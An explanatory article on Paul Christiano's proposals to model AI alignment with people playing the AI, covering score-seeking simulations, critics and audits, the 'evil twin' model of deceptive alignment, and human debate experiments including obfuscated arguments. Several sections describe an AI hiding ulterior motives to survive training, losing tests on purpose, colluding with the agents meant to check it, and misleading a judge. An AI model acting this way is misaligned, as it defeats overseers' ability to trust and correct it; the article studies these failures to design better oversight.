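# Paul Christiano's proposal to study AI alignment with people in the role of the AI

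## A thought experiment about people who care only about their score

In the mid-2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested having people play the part of an AI, so that researchers could study how to make AI do what its users want before anyone had built a very capable one. People can already plan, explain, persuade and mislead, so they can present some of the difficulties Christiano expected from later systems.

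The central difficulty comes from training on human ratings. A person rates what the system produces, and training adjusts the system to earn higher ratings. This does little harm while the rater can tell good work from bad, but the system may come to know more than the rater. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that is a world-class party planner and gets its reward from a less expert user. The planner has to produce a plan that looks good to the user, which may not be a good plan. If the planner's income depended on the party, it would use its full skill to make the party profitable. Christiano wanted to close the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other ends.

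He called this problem "AI control". The label was unsettled at the time, and in November 2016 he published a post titled *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*. In March 2017, a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website still listed his essay on directions and desiderata for "AI control", while *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a later guide by another writer, lists what is apparently the same essay under "AI alignment". By 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was defining alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. "AI control" has since acquired another meaning. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA uses it for the monitoring, constraints and kill switches that restrain a system if it acts against human interests.

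A related term is *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, described an early version called "scalable supervision", for cases where checking the real objective often is impractical.

Two of Christiano's posts use people as models of AI. *Modeling AI control with humans* is a thought experiment about simulated people. Only *Human arguments and AI control* proposes an actual experiment, in which real experts advise a judge who does not know their field. Both belong to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series of about forty posts from the mid-2010s. He last edited its landing page on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, on 2 February 2016.

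### The simulated person and the score

In the thought experiment, the operators have a program that simulates a human being, and they can run as many copies as their hardware allows. They send input to each copy and receive its output over a binary channel. At any time they can give a copy a score, stop it, save a snapshot of its state or restart it from an earlier snapshot. The simulated person is normal except for caring only about making their next score as high as possible.

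Christiano filled in some details for readers who like a concrete picture. The person lives in a world much like ours and reaches the operators through a special computer. After each score the person gets some time to rest and enjoy life, and then the operators reset the rest of the simulated world. The person's goal is to maximize

E[next score | the next score is not ⊥]

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given that". Computer scientists often use ⊥ for a missing or undefined value. Operators can give ⊥ instead of an ordinary score, though Christiano does not explain why they would. Under the formula, the person disregards every case in which the next score is ⊥.

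Suppose, for example, that a cautious plan is certain to earn a 7, while a reckless plan has an even chance of earning a 9 or of failing so badly that the operators respond with ⊥. If ⊥ counted as zero, the reckless plan would be worth 4.5 on average, and the person would choose the cautious one. But Christiano's formula ignores outcomes that receive ⊥, so the reckless plan is worth 9. The person therefore chooses the reckless plan, which means that operators who used ⊥ to punish bad work would be encouraging it.

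The word "next" also matters, because a person who cares only about the next score has no reason to accept a low one now for a later advantage. Christiano made a similar assumption in another post on the blog, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*. In episodic reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives rewards in separate stretches called episodes. Christiano assumed that the learner maximizes its performance in each episode independently, and he suggested that resetting the learner between episodes could help bring this about.

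### The helpful benchmark

Christiano asked whether operators can combine these self-interested simulations into a system that serves the operators' interests. To measure success, he imagined a second set of simulations, identical in cost and ability, in which the person wants to be as helpful as possible to whoever is at the other end of the channel. Operators can stop, start and copy them in the same way. Only the motive differs, so it accounts for any shortfall against this benchmark. A failure does not count if the helpful person could not have done the task either.

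*The steering problem*, an earlier formulation, uses a similar test. Christiano asked whether someone with access to human-level abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human named Hugh. The program passes if people can efficiently convert any project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program. In *Scalable AI control*, he acknowledged that this problem was imprecise and relied on tidy abilities that might not match the ones researchers would develop. A simulated person with a stated goal at least makes the ability and the motive specific.

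Christiano graded possible solutions by how much usefulness they lose. Ideally, the loss would be a small fixed overhead, however large the task. He would also be happy with a small multiplicative loss, such as taking 10% longer, or even a moderate one, such as taking three times as long. A solution that took 1,000 times as long would interest him but not make him happy. For a job that takes the helpful simulation ten hours, these solutions would take 11 hours, 30 hours and 10,000 hours (more than a year).

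In an invented example based on the party planner, a user wants a garden party for sixty guests, knows nothing about catering and will score the plan after reading it. The score-maximizing human writes an attractive menu with a low total price. This planner knows that the caterer's quote leaves out waiting staff and that the garden has no shelter from rain, but mentions neither because that would make the plan less appealing. The helpful human knows the same facts, adds waiters and a tent, and writes a plan that costs more and is duller to read. An inexperienced user may well give the first plan the higher score, and a solution has to overcome this.

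The operators could wait until after the party to give the score. This works for parties but is little use when results take decades to appear or a failure would be too harmful to allow. They could also have a second simulation criticize the plan, and give the critic a high score for any fault that the user accepts as real. The critic mentions the missing waiters, the user calls the caterer, and the planner's score falls. A planner who expects this will include the waiters from the start. Two simulations take roughly twice the resources of one, which is within the threefold loss that Christiano would accept.

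However, the critic also cares only about a score, and will invent a fault if the user cannot tell it from a real one. The arrangement helps only to the extent that real faults are easier to establish than false ones. Christiano also warned in *The steering problem* that agents set to check one another might collude to defeat the checks. He suggested making their interactions essentially zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, or using more agents to report signs of collusion, but he still considered collusion a serious obstacle.

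Random audits might take less work than a permanent critic. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the plan was to train an AI to answer questions about why it acted as it did, examine some of its answers very thoroughly, and punish it severely for any that seemed subversive. The punishment has to be severe to make up for how rarely audits happen. Suppose an honest party plan earns a 7 and a misleading one earns a 9 unless an audit exposes it. If operators audit one plan in twenty, the honest plan has the higher expected score only if exposure brings a score below −31.

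Operators also need a way to test their checks. In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano proposed staging arguments in which one side gets more time or information but has to defend an obviously false claim. If that side wins, the operators have found a flaw in their procedure with little harm done. The test relies on the agent caring only about the current episode. An agent that cared about later episodes could lose on purpose and save the trick for when more was at stake.

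### How machine learning fits the picture

The thought experiment is relevant to AI only if real training methods resemble it, and Christiano compared it with the main ones. Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, fits very well. The operators show the person examples and base each score on the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer was. When training ends, they take a snapshot and use it from then on. In online learning, the system keeps learning while in use, so the operators keep giving scores. Episodic reinforcement learning also fits well if the person sees the rewards within an episode as ordinary information. At the end of the episode, the operators give the average discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight, as the score.

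The comparison to a single simulated person fits generative models, which produce new images or text, less well because it is unclear how to score each output. Christiano pointed out that researchers often build such models from a few parts that each have a goal. In an adversarial network, for instance, one part makes samples and another tries to tell them from real data. Unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, raises a similar problem because it may have no obvious objective. (The copy of the post on the website Arbital has "supervised" here, probably by mistake.) Operators could still ask the person to predict upcoming data, then score the predictions. Developers train current language models in roughly this way on text before using ratings and other rewards.

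The thought experiment fits some kinds of engineering poorly. Christiano gave the example of many approaches to robotics, in which programmers write special-purpose algorithms that encode both how to do a task and the behavior they intend. With these algorithms, there is no general score-seeker to direct.

### Whether solutions would carry over

Because most learning algorithms fit the setup, Christiano expected that a robust solution for real AI would also solve the toy problem. He therefore concluded that until someone can solve the toy problem, it is hard to argue that AI control is fully resolved, since developers might one day have systems with abilities like those of the simulated people.

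Christiano considered the objection that the real solution might need new ways of combining reward-seeking parts that nobody has invented yet. He answered that such inventions would only make the toy problem richer. But some alignment methods don't work by combining parts. For instance, a method that detects deception by examining a neural network's internal activity has no clear counterpart in a setup where operators work with inputs, outputs, scores and snapshots. Such a method might help to align a real AI without solving the toy problem, so the inference from the real problem to the toy one is weaker than he suggested.

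He was more cautious about the opposite inference, from solving the toy problem to solving the problem for AI. A solution to the toy problem would give researchers an immediate candidate solution for AI, because they could replace each simulated person with a reinforcement learner. But they would still have more work to do, and problems could appear that the idealized version leaves out. In *Scalable AI control* he described the same risk for analogies in general, using a game in which a weak AI with hard-to-communicate goals directs a more powerful AI assistant. The weak AI might simply pass its reward signal to the assistant, which human users could not do. He thought there was a good chance that such difficulties would be fatal to these analogies.

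*Modeling AI control with humans* lists three important differences between the simulated person and a real AI, and adjusts the toy problem for each. One is that an AI may be much worse than people at some things, even if it is powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano worried most that it might understand people and their values poorly, since people can imagine themselves in one another's position and have evolved abilities for doing so. In the party example, the operators never have to explain that guests dislike standing in the rain. Christiano therefore wanted solutions that depend on as few abilities as possible and still work when the simulated person is well below human level in some respects. Ignorance of people is a less likely weakness than it seemed in the mid-2010s, now that language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, but a solution could still depend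 on some other ability that an AI lacks.

An AI may also be far better than people at many tasks. To account for this, Christiano replaced the single person with a civilization of geniuses who think for years during each second of the simulation. Ideally a solution would still work however capable the simulated people became. This is a very demanding requirement for the arrangement with a planner and a critic, because both simulations become more capable while the user who must choose between them stays the same.

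The last difference concerns errors in training. A training procedure might produce a model that tries to solve the task, or one that tries to survive. The second would give good answers as long as that helped it survive, and might then behave strangely at a bad moment. Researchers now call this possibility "deceptive alignment". Christiano did not think his particular scenario was likely, but he strongly preferred schemes that could cope with it, because a scheme that could not would have a significant chance of other serious problems.

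To represent such errors, he put two people in the simulation. At each step the operators deal with one of them at random, and they gradually shift toward whichever has scored better. One person wants only to maximize reward. The other, the "evil twin", has an ulterior motive, such as influencing the operators' world, and earns high scores in order to stay in the game. If the twin scores as well as the honest score-seeker for a thousand steps, the operators still consult the twin about half the time. A single harmful answer at step 1,001 could do damage before the operators shifted away from the twin. Christiano concluded that operators need to exert "positive pressure" toward exactly the behavior they want, and cannot rely on a good record. The evil twin also defeats the test that uses obviously false claims, because it cares about more than the next score and may lose an argument on purpose.

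## An experiment with self-interested experts and a lay judge

*Human arguments and AI control* starts by defining an action as good to the extent that the user would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Christiano contrasted this with a judgment made after long, idealized reflection. Nobody can carry out idealized reflection, but developers could train an AI to write explanations. As with the party planner, though, training would reward whatever convinced the user. The definition is therefore useful only if people can tell good actions from bad ones using explanations designed to persuade them.

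Such explanations might depend on unfamiliar concepts that need explanations of their own, and they would have to cover the evidence against a conclusion as well as the evidence for it. The user could have systems with different goals write different parts. Christiano wanted to know whether such explanations were possible even in principle, or whether a system will always reach some conclusions that it cannot justify to anyone else.

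The AI of the mid-2010s was of little use for studying the problem. The problem is most interesting when a system is more sophisticated than its user, like a brilliant expert explaining something to a layperson. But the system also has to communicate with people and have some grasp of what they know and believe. Without that, Christiano wrote, it is like a four-year-old trying to explain their reasoning. Human experts meet both conditions, so he proposed studying them.

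### The design

The experiment needs a few experts in some field, a user who barely understands it, and a hard question. Christiano's examples are finance professionals "helping" a consumer choose financial products, and physicists "helping" an undergraduate predict the result of a new high-energy experiment. The experts do not care about the user or the truth. The user has little time and wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared.

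The user can influence the experts only through their incentives, which the user controls more or less completely, much as AI designers control training. The experts are therefore like the score-maximizing human in the thought experiment, except that researchers can recruit them.

Christiano suggested sessions of two to eight hours. He did not know which fields or questions would work best, and thought the easiest way to find out might be to try some. Researchers would measure success by comparing the user's answer with the one the experts would have given, the known truth, or the view of a higher authority. In the physics example, the result of the real experiment is a clear standard. In finance, a sensible investment can lose money through bad luck, so the experts' honest opinion may be a better standard than the eventual return.

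The experts could play for pretend money, treating the exercise as a game and trying in good faith to win. Researchers who pay their experts could instead tie the pay to the outcome, but Christiano expected good faith to matter more. He also wanted the same experts to face several users in turn, and to meet afterwards to improve their strategies. Otherwise, a system of incentives might seem to work only because nobody had yet found a way to defeat it.

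### Paying experts to disagree

The simplest system in the post uses two experts. One makes a recommendation, the other argues against it, and the user rewards whichever is more persuasive. Christiano examined this idea at greater length in *Adversarial collaboration*, a post about an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer. If the staff are designing a computer chip layout, the employer can easily test each proposal and pay by results. But if they are designing an AI that will be smarter than any of them and act on its own, tests would not expose an AI that secretly served the staff, because it could hide its motive as the evil twin does. The employer therefore has team A propose a plan and team B argue against it.

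Christiano wanted team B to be the stronger side. Ideally it would know everything team A knows and could listen in on team A's thinking, which would make deliberate deception very difficult. But a strong critic can find something wrong with almost any plan, so he suggested letting team A reply, counting only significant flaws, and declaring some contests a tie, in which case the employer drops the plan but team B earns nothing.

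The employer also has to decide when to reward team A. If it rewards plans that sound good at first, team A will keep submitting attractive plans with hidden flaws. Rewarding only plans that survive team B's criticism gives team A a reason to design plans whose flaws team B cannot explain. Christiano preferred the first rule, if it works, because surviving criticism is better evidence that a plan is good when nobody designed the plan to survive it.

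*Delegating to a mixed crowd* describes a more elaborate scheme, which Christiano called very rough. A user has ten programs with human-level abilities. One or two are probably helpful, but the others may be malicious. Each program starts with a budget of points and runs slowly unless it spends some on more computing power. Any program can propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot or a message to the user, and estimate what the user would pay for the time spent thinking it up. Any other program can challenge the action or the estimate. The two then argue, and the user arbitrates.

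Unless a challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer receives its payment. If one does succeed, the action is blocked and the proposer compensates the challenger. The agents can also win or lose points during the argument by betting on what the user will believe after hearing all of it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose agents A and B have 100 points each. A spends 10 on computing power and proposes a message advising the user to put their savings in a certain fund, at a price of 30 points. B objects that the message leaves out a yearly fee of 3%. Each bets 15 points on the user's verdict, and a successful challenger gets 20 points from the proposer. The round can end in three ways:

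| Outcome | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no challenge | 120 | 100 |
| The user accepts B's challenge | 55 | 135 |
| The user rejects B's challenge | 135 | 85 |

B gains 35 points if the challenge succeeds and loses 15 if it fails, so B gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of convincing the user is above 30%, even if B made up the fee. Larger bets discourage weak challenges. With 60 points at stake on each side, B would need a chance of about 43%. But if the user usually believes an invented fee, B gains on average by inventing one, however large the bet.

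Christiano guessed that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked. The user might have to settle very frequent and complicated arguments between extremely smart opponents while spending almost no time on them. He thought betting could help by directing the user's attention to claims on which the agents strongly disagreed. If the arguments worked, helpful agents could probably take points from malicious ones that interfered with them. A helpful agent could also propose changes to the rules if its initial budget was large enough to make the case.

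The user could employ agents who care only about points, but Christiano warned that collusion then becomes a significant concern. In the example, ten such agents could take turns overcharging while the other nine kept quiet. The proposed experiment also faces this risk because its experts are supposed to be self-interested, and colleagues from the same field might easily agree to collude. Even in a zero-sum contest with a single prize, the two experts could agree to split the money afterwards.

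Christiano mentioned that the points scheme could also be used to delegate work to people. He wrote that the first step would be to learn whether people can argue well enough for it to work.

### How AI might differ from the experts

Christiano again considered how AI might differ from the people standing in for it, since a very sophisticated system might still be unable to explain itself. He replied that success depends on both the AI's ability to explain and the person's ability to evaluate the explanation, and that his experiment concerned only the person's ability. Researchers could study the AI's ability separately, using existing algorithms. Current language models explain their answers fluently, but the explanations may not reflect how the models reached those answers.

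The gap in ability may also be much larger between a user and an AI than between a layperson and an expert. Christiano replied that experts with plenty of time are already considerably more capable than laypeople with little. He expected that human contributions to AI control would no longer be relevant by the time AI had a much larger lead than that over its users. This reply is not entirely convincing, because even if AI systems took over the research, people would still have to decide whether to trust the results, which is the problem the experiment is meant to study.

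Christiano was more concerned that AI might think in unfamiliar ways. A lay judge has a lifetime of experience with how people reason and why they lie, but that experience may be of little help with an AI. He accepted that success with human experts would leave more work on "alien" minds. Still, if a method worked across a large gap in ability with little loss of performance, he would take that as a sign it could scale.

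Human experts may also "play nice", keeping to the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would benefit them, or they may be bad at deception. Christiano wanted to watch for this and try to avoid it, and the repeated games and strategy meetings are partly meant to help. It is a serious problem for any encouraging result, because a judge who can detect deception by reluctant or unskilled liars may not detect it in a system trained to be as persuasive as possible.

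### Debate between AI systems

A similar contest later became a proposal for training AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game between two AI agents, with a human judge. The three, who worked at OpenAI, came across the idea while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's proposal for answering hard questions by dividing them into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI. In its simplest form, the game has four steps:

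1. Both agents see a question, *q*.
2. Each agent states an answer, *a*₀ or *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁.
4. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning. For example, a user asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each agent has an incentive to raise the objection most likely to defeat the other.

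The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but considered it an empirical question for any particular setting. Neither agent in their game has to attack a good answer, as the critic does in Christiano's contest between a recommender and a critic. Both can defend the truth, and the hope is that training would teach them to do so. For experiments with people, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning one side to lie, since people might be honest simply because they prefer to be. If the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy.

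Existing AI was weaker than people at most tasks, so the debaters in the experiments were given extra information in place of extra ability. In one experiment, two programs saw a whole handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest program and a lying one declared which digit they would argue for and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

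People played a similar game with pictures of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything to the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. If the honest player pointed out a cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. The honest player usually won these informal games. For harder questions, the paper suggested debates between people who have more time, information or expertise than the judge. *Human arguments and AI control* describes essentially the same experiment.

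### People in place of machine debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argued for running such experiments straight away. Whether debate works depends partly on how well people judge arguments, which machine learning research alone cannot settle. AI systems could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and judges. They described this as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. In their version, everyone would know the debaters were people.

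Irving and Askell conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could reach a better verdict once an honest debater points out the bias. A judge who welcomes anything that confirms the bias would reward debaters for exploiting it, and might do worse than without a debate. If so, debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and fail with those below it. They called this only an intuition. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They hoped that selection and training could produce "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified unusually accurate forecasters.

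In its *Factored Cognition* project, the nonprofit Ought was already using people to study a method closely related to amplification. It asked whether people who each do a small task without seeing the whole problem, each acting as part of a single reasoner, can together solve a hard problem. In one experiment, Ought (2020) had experts make true or false claims about film reviews and support them with smaller claims and quotations, while other experts chose quotations as rebuttals. Each judge assessed one step without seeing the others, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. For 49 claims with two levels of support, the best settings gave 69% accuracy, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave 55% or 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same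 steps and often failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

For debate, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* listed several requirements for a good test question. The researchers have to know the answer, the false answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. The judge needs some facts to check, but neither debater should be able to give a complete proof in the time allowed. Tone of voice, or the extra time it takes to invent a lie, should not reveal who is lying. The game with cats and dogs does badly on the last point, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is much harder for the dishonest player, but a trained AI might have no trouble doing it.

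Irving and Askell worried most about false reassurance, in which an experiment suggests that a method works when it does not. Scientists, for instance, may be skilled only at trying to tell the truth. If they lie badly, honest debaters will win for a reason that does not apply to AI. Irving and Askell suggested having debaters practice against one another and keeping those who win most often, although there might still be a better way of lying.

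Christiano took part in a few informal debates at OpenAI that showed how much the rules matter. One was about whether problems that computers can solve quickly using random choices can probably also be solved quickly without them. The layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater did not know what the layperson was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be a lie. That judge and the others who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater, but Irving and Askell presented the transcript only as an example and warned against treating it as data.

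## Physics debates between people at OpenAI, 2019–2020

The closest thing to Christiano's experiment took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, when he, Elizabeth Barnes, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving organized debates between people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reasoned in *Writeup* that rules that make experts helpful to a layperson might also work for training AI, and that if no such rules existed, training an AI with superhuman expertise would probably be difficult too.

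Each debate had two debaters who understood the question and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead the judge. In *Human arguments and AI control*, by contrast, all the experts are self-interested and nobody has to tell the truth. Fixing the roles let the team see directly whether the honest debater won.

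The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water, but a judge can easily come to believe that the bubble matters. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about the odd behavior of slinkies was unsuitable because the team could see what happened in videos but couldn't find a convincing explanation.

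At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk were to judge the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

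This changed what the team wanted to measure. In theory, an honest debater has a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not show that the advantage existed in practice. The team now wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding, and wanted participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. This was a goal for future rules, and it was quicker to check than a statistical comparison. From then on the team mostly debated internally, looked for ways the liar could win, and changed the rules to prevent them. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

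### Evasion and structured debate

In the early debates, the liar often avoided the weak part of the argument. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and added a new question to try to gain control of the debate. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. A liar could also break the problem down in a misleading way and make only true statements within that framework. The honest debater then had to argue against an explanation that already sounded complete.

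Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format:

1. Both debaters present their arguments at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims and a limit of 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the debaters reach a set number of rounds, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the last round. Its winner wins the whole debate.

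The judge therefore has to settle only one narrow point. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. It also told judges that exactly one debater was honest, so that a single exposed lie could decide the result. That instruction might cause trouble in training, where both debaters may start out dishonest. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater that becomes slightly more honest may gain nothing.

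The team kept working on the format in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a rule under which debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can earn those points back by exposing it, while a liar who keeps changing the subject loses points.

They also changed how they scored debaters who disagreed about a probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%. The liar's answer will look slightly better 98% of the time, so counting wins would reward exaggeration. A logarithmic score instead measures how strongly the outcome favors one estimate over the other. The liar gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating loses points on average.

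### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrowing the debate created a new problem, because a short claim taken out of context can have several meanings. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the liar argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement would increase, so water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice does increase, but the total does not, and water would spill only if the total increased. The liar could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

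A simpler example from Barnes and colleagues concerns prime numbers. The liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. To defend the five, the liar counts three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10", which works only if "between" both includes and excludes 5. If it includes 5, the second count is correct (5 and 7), but the liar has counted 5 twice and has only four different primes. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7.

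Cross-examination forces the liar to choose one meaning. The honest debater puts a question to a copy of the liar, saved just after the liar wrote the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. In the example, it says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater attacks the second count and wins. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. The rules also let the honest debater ask the same question several times, so that a liar who answers at random will produce a contradiction to show the judge.

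The team could not copy people in this way, as they could software, so they needed substitutes. In *good-faith backtracking*, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round in which the opponent made the unclear statement. The opponent commits to a meaning and they replay the debate from there. If they finish without going back, each could predict the other's answers, which has much the same effect as committing to them in advance. But a debater who is about to lose could go back repeatedly, so the method works only if the person playing the liar respects the spirit of the rules.

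The other substitute, which the researchers had not tested, gives each debater a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If debater A suspects that debater B has changed a meaning, B's partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question as B. A's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from B's partner. If the guess is correct, A's team wins the debate, because an answer shaped by later events should look different from one that was not. One weakness is that a random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose could make a challenge without suspecting anything.

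### What the theory assumed

The hope that honesty would win came partly from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues had shown that if both debaters play perfectly, debate can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, even though the judge can do only a modest amount of work. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

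Suppose the liar gives a false result for a computation with about a million steps. The honest debater asks for the state of the computation halfway through. At least one half must contain an error, so the honest debater picks that half and asks for the state at its midpoint. After about 20 rounds, one step remains, and the judge can check it.

This works only if the judge can read a full description of each state. When the states are too large for that, the liar can describe them vaguely, as in the iceberg debate. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar about any single detail. Barnes and colleagues found that this extends debate to NEXP, a class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. For a question of size 100, such a proof could have around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than anyone could write down.

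But the honest debater has to know which half contains the error, and finding out may require running the entire computation. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but the team hoped that an AI would have shortcuts for finding errors in enormous arguments. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. In their analogy, debaters with realistic limits can establish only answers in a much smaller class called MA, where the whole proof is short enough to write out and check.

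### Obfuscated arguments

The practical form of this problem is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, one of these two claims must be false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The honest debater knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true, so can only guess which claim to attack. The liar then splits each claim in two in the same way, using a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. An honest debater who guesses at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding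 it.

In a physics debate, the liar looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After many such steps, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

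Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits made by multiplying two large primes so that it would be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. The liar nevertheless says that it is prime, because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these two claims about factors is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. The liar then replies that the proof must contain a mistake, but that nobody can say where.

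Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater could probably win this example by persuading the judge that a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest ones also depended on many steps. Two unfinished honest arguments already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favor the honest side.

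An honest argument and an obfuscated one look almost the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says a complicated argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably has an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one. With one error among 1,024 steps, a judge who checked 20 at random would find it about 2% of the time. The judge could reject all long arguments that depend on every step, but would then reject honest ones too.

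The evidence that people can do this reliably is thin. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written some such arguments, reviewed them and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic, but did not think the work should necessarily convince others.

An expert's knowledge may also come from experience that does not fit into an argument. A physicist may know from having solved many problems of a certain kind that they are easier to solve with energy than with forces. Barnes and Christiano were considering an approach to such knowledge called "learning the prior". Barnes illustrated it for Filan with people who label photographs of dogs but know nothing about breeds. An ordinary image classifier might learn to recognize huskies by the snow behind them. Under this approach, a computer would search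 for written instructions that help people label the known examples correctly and that people also find plausible. People would reject a rule about snow and accept one about pointed ears and thick fur. Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for investigating this approach than experiments with people.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offered a theoretical reply to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then splits that claim in turn. At the end, the judge decides a single small claim. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction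 she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other. In earlier rounds, the protocol checks Bob's estimate for a claim against his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. Bob can win without finding the error, as long as his uncertainty is reasonable.

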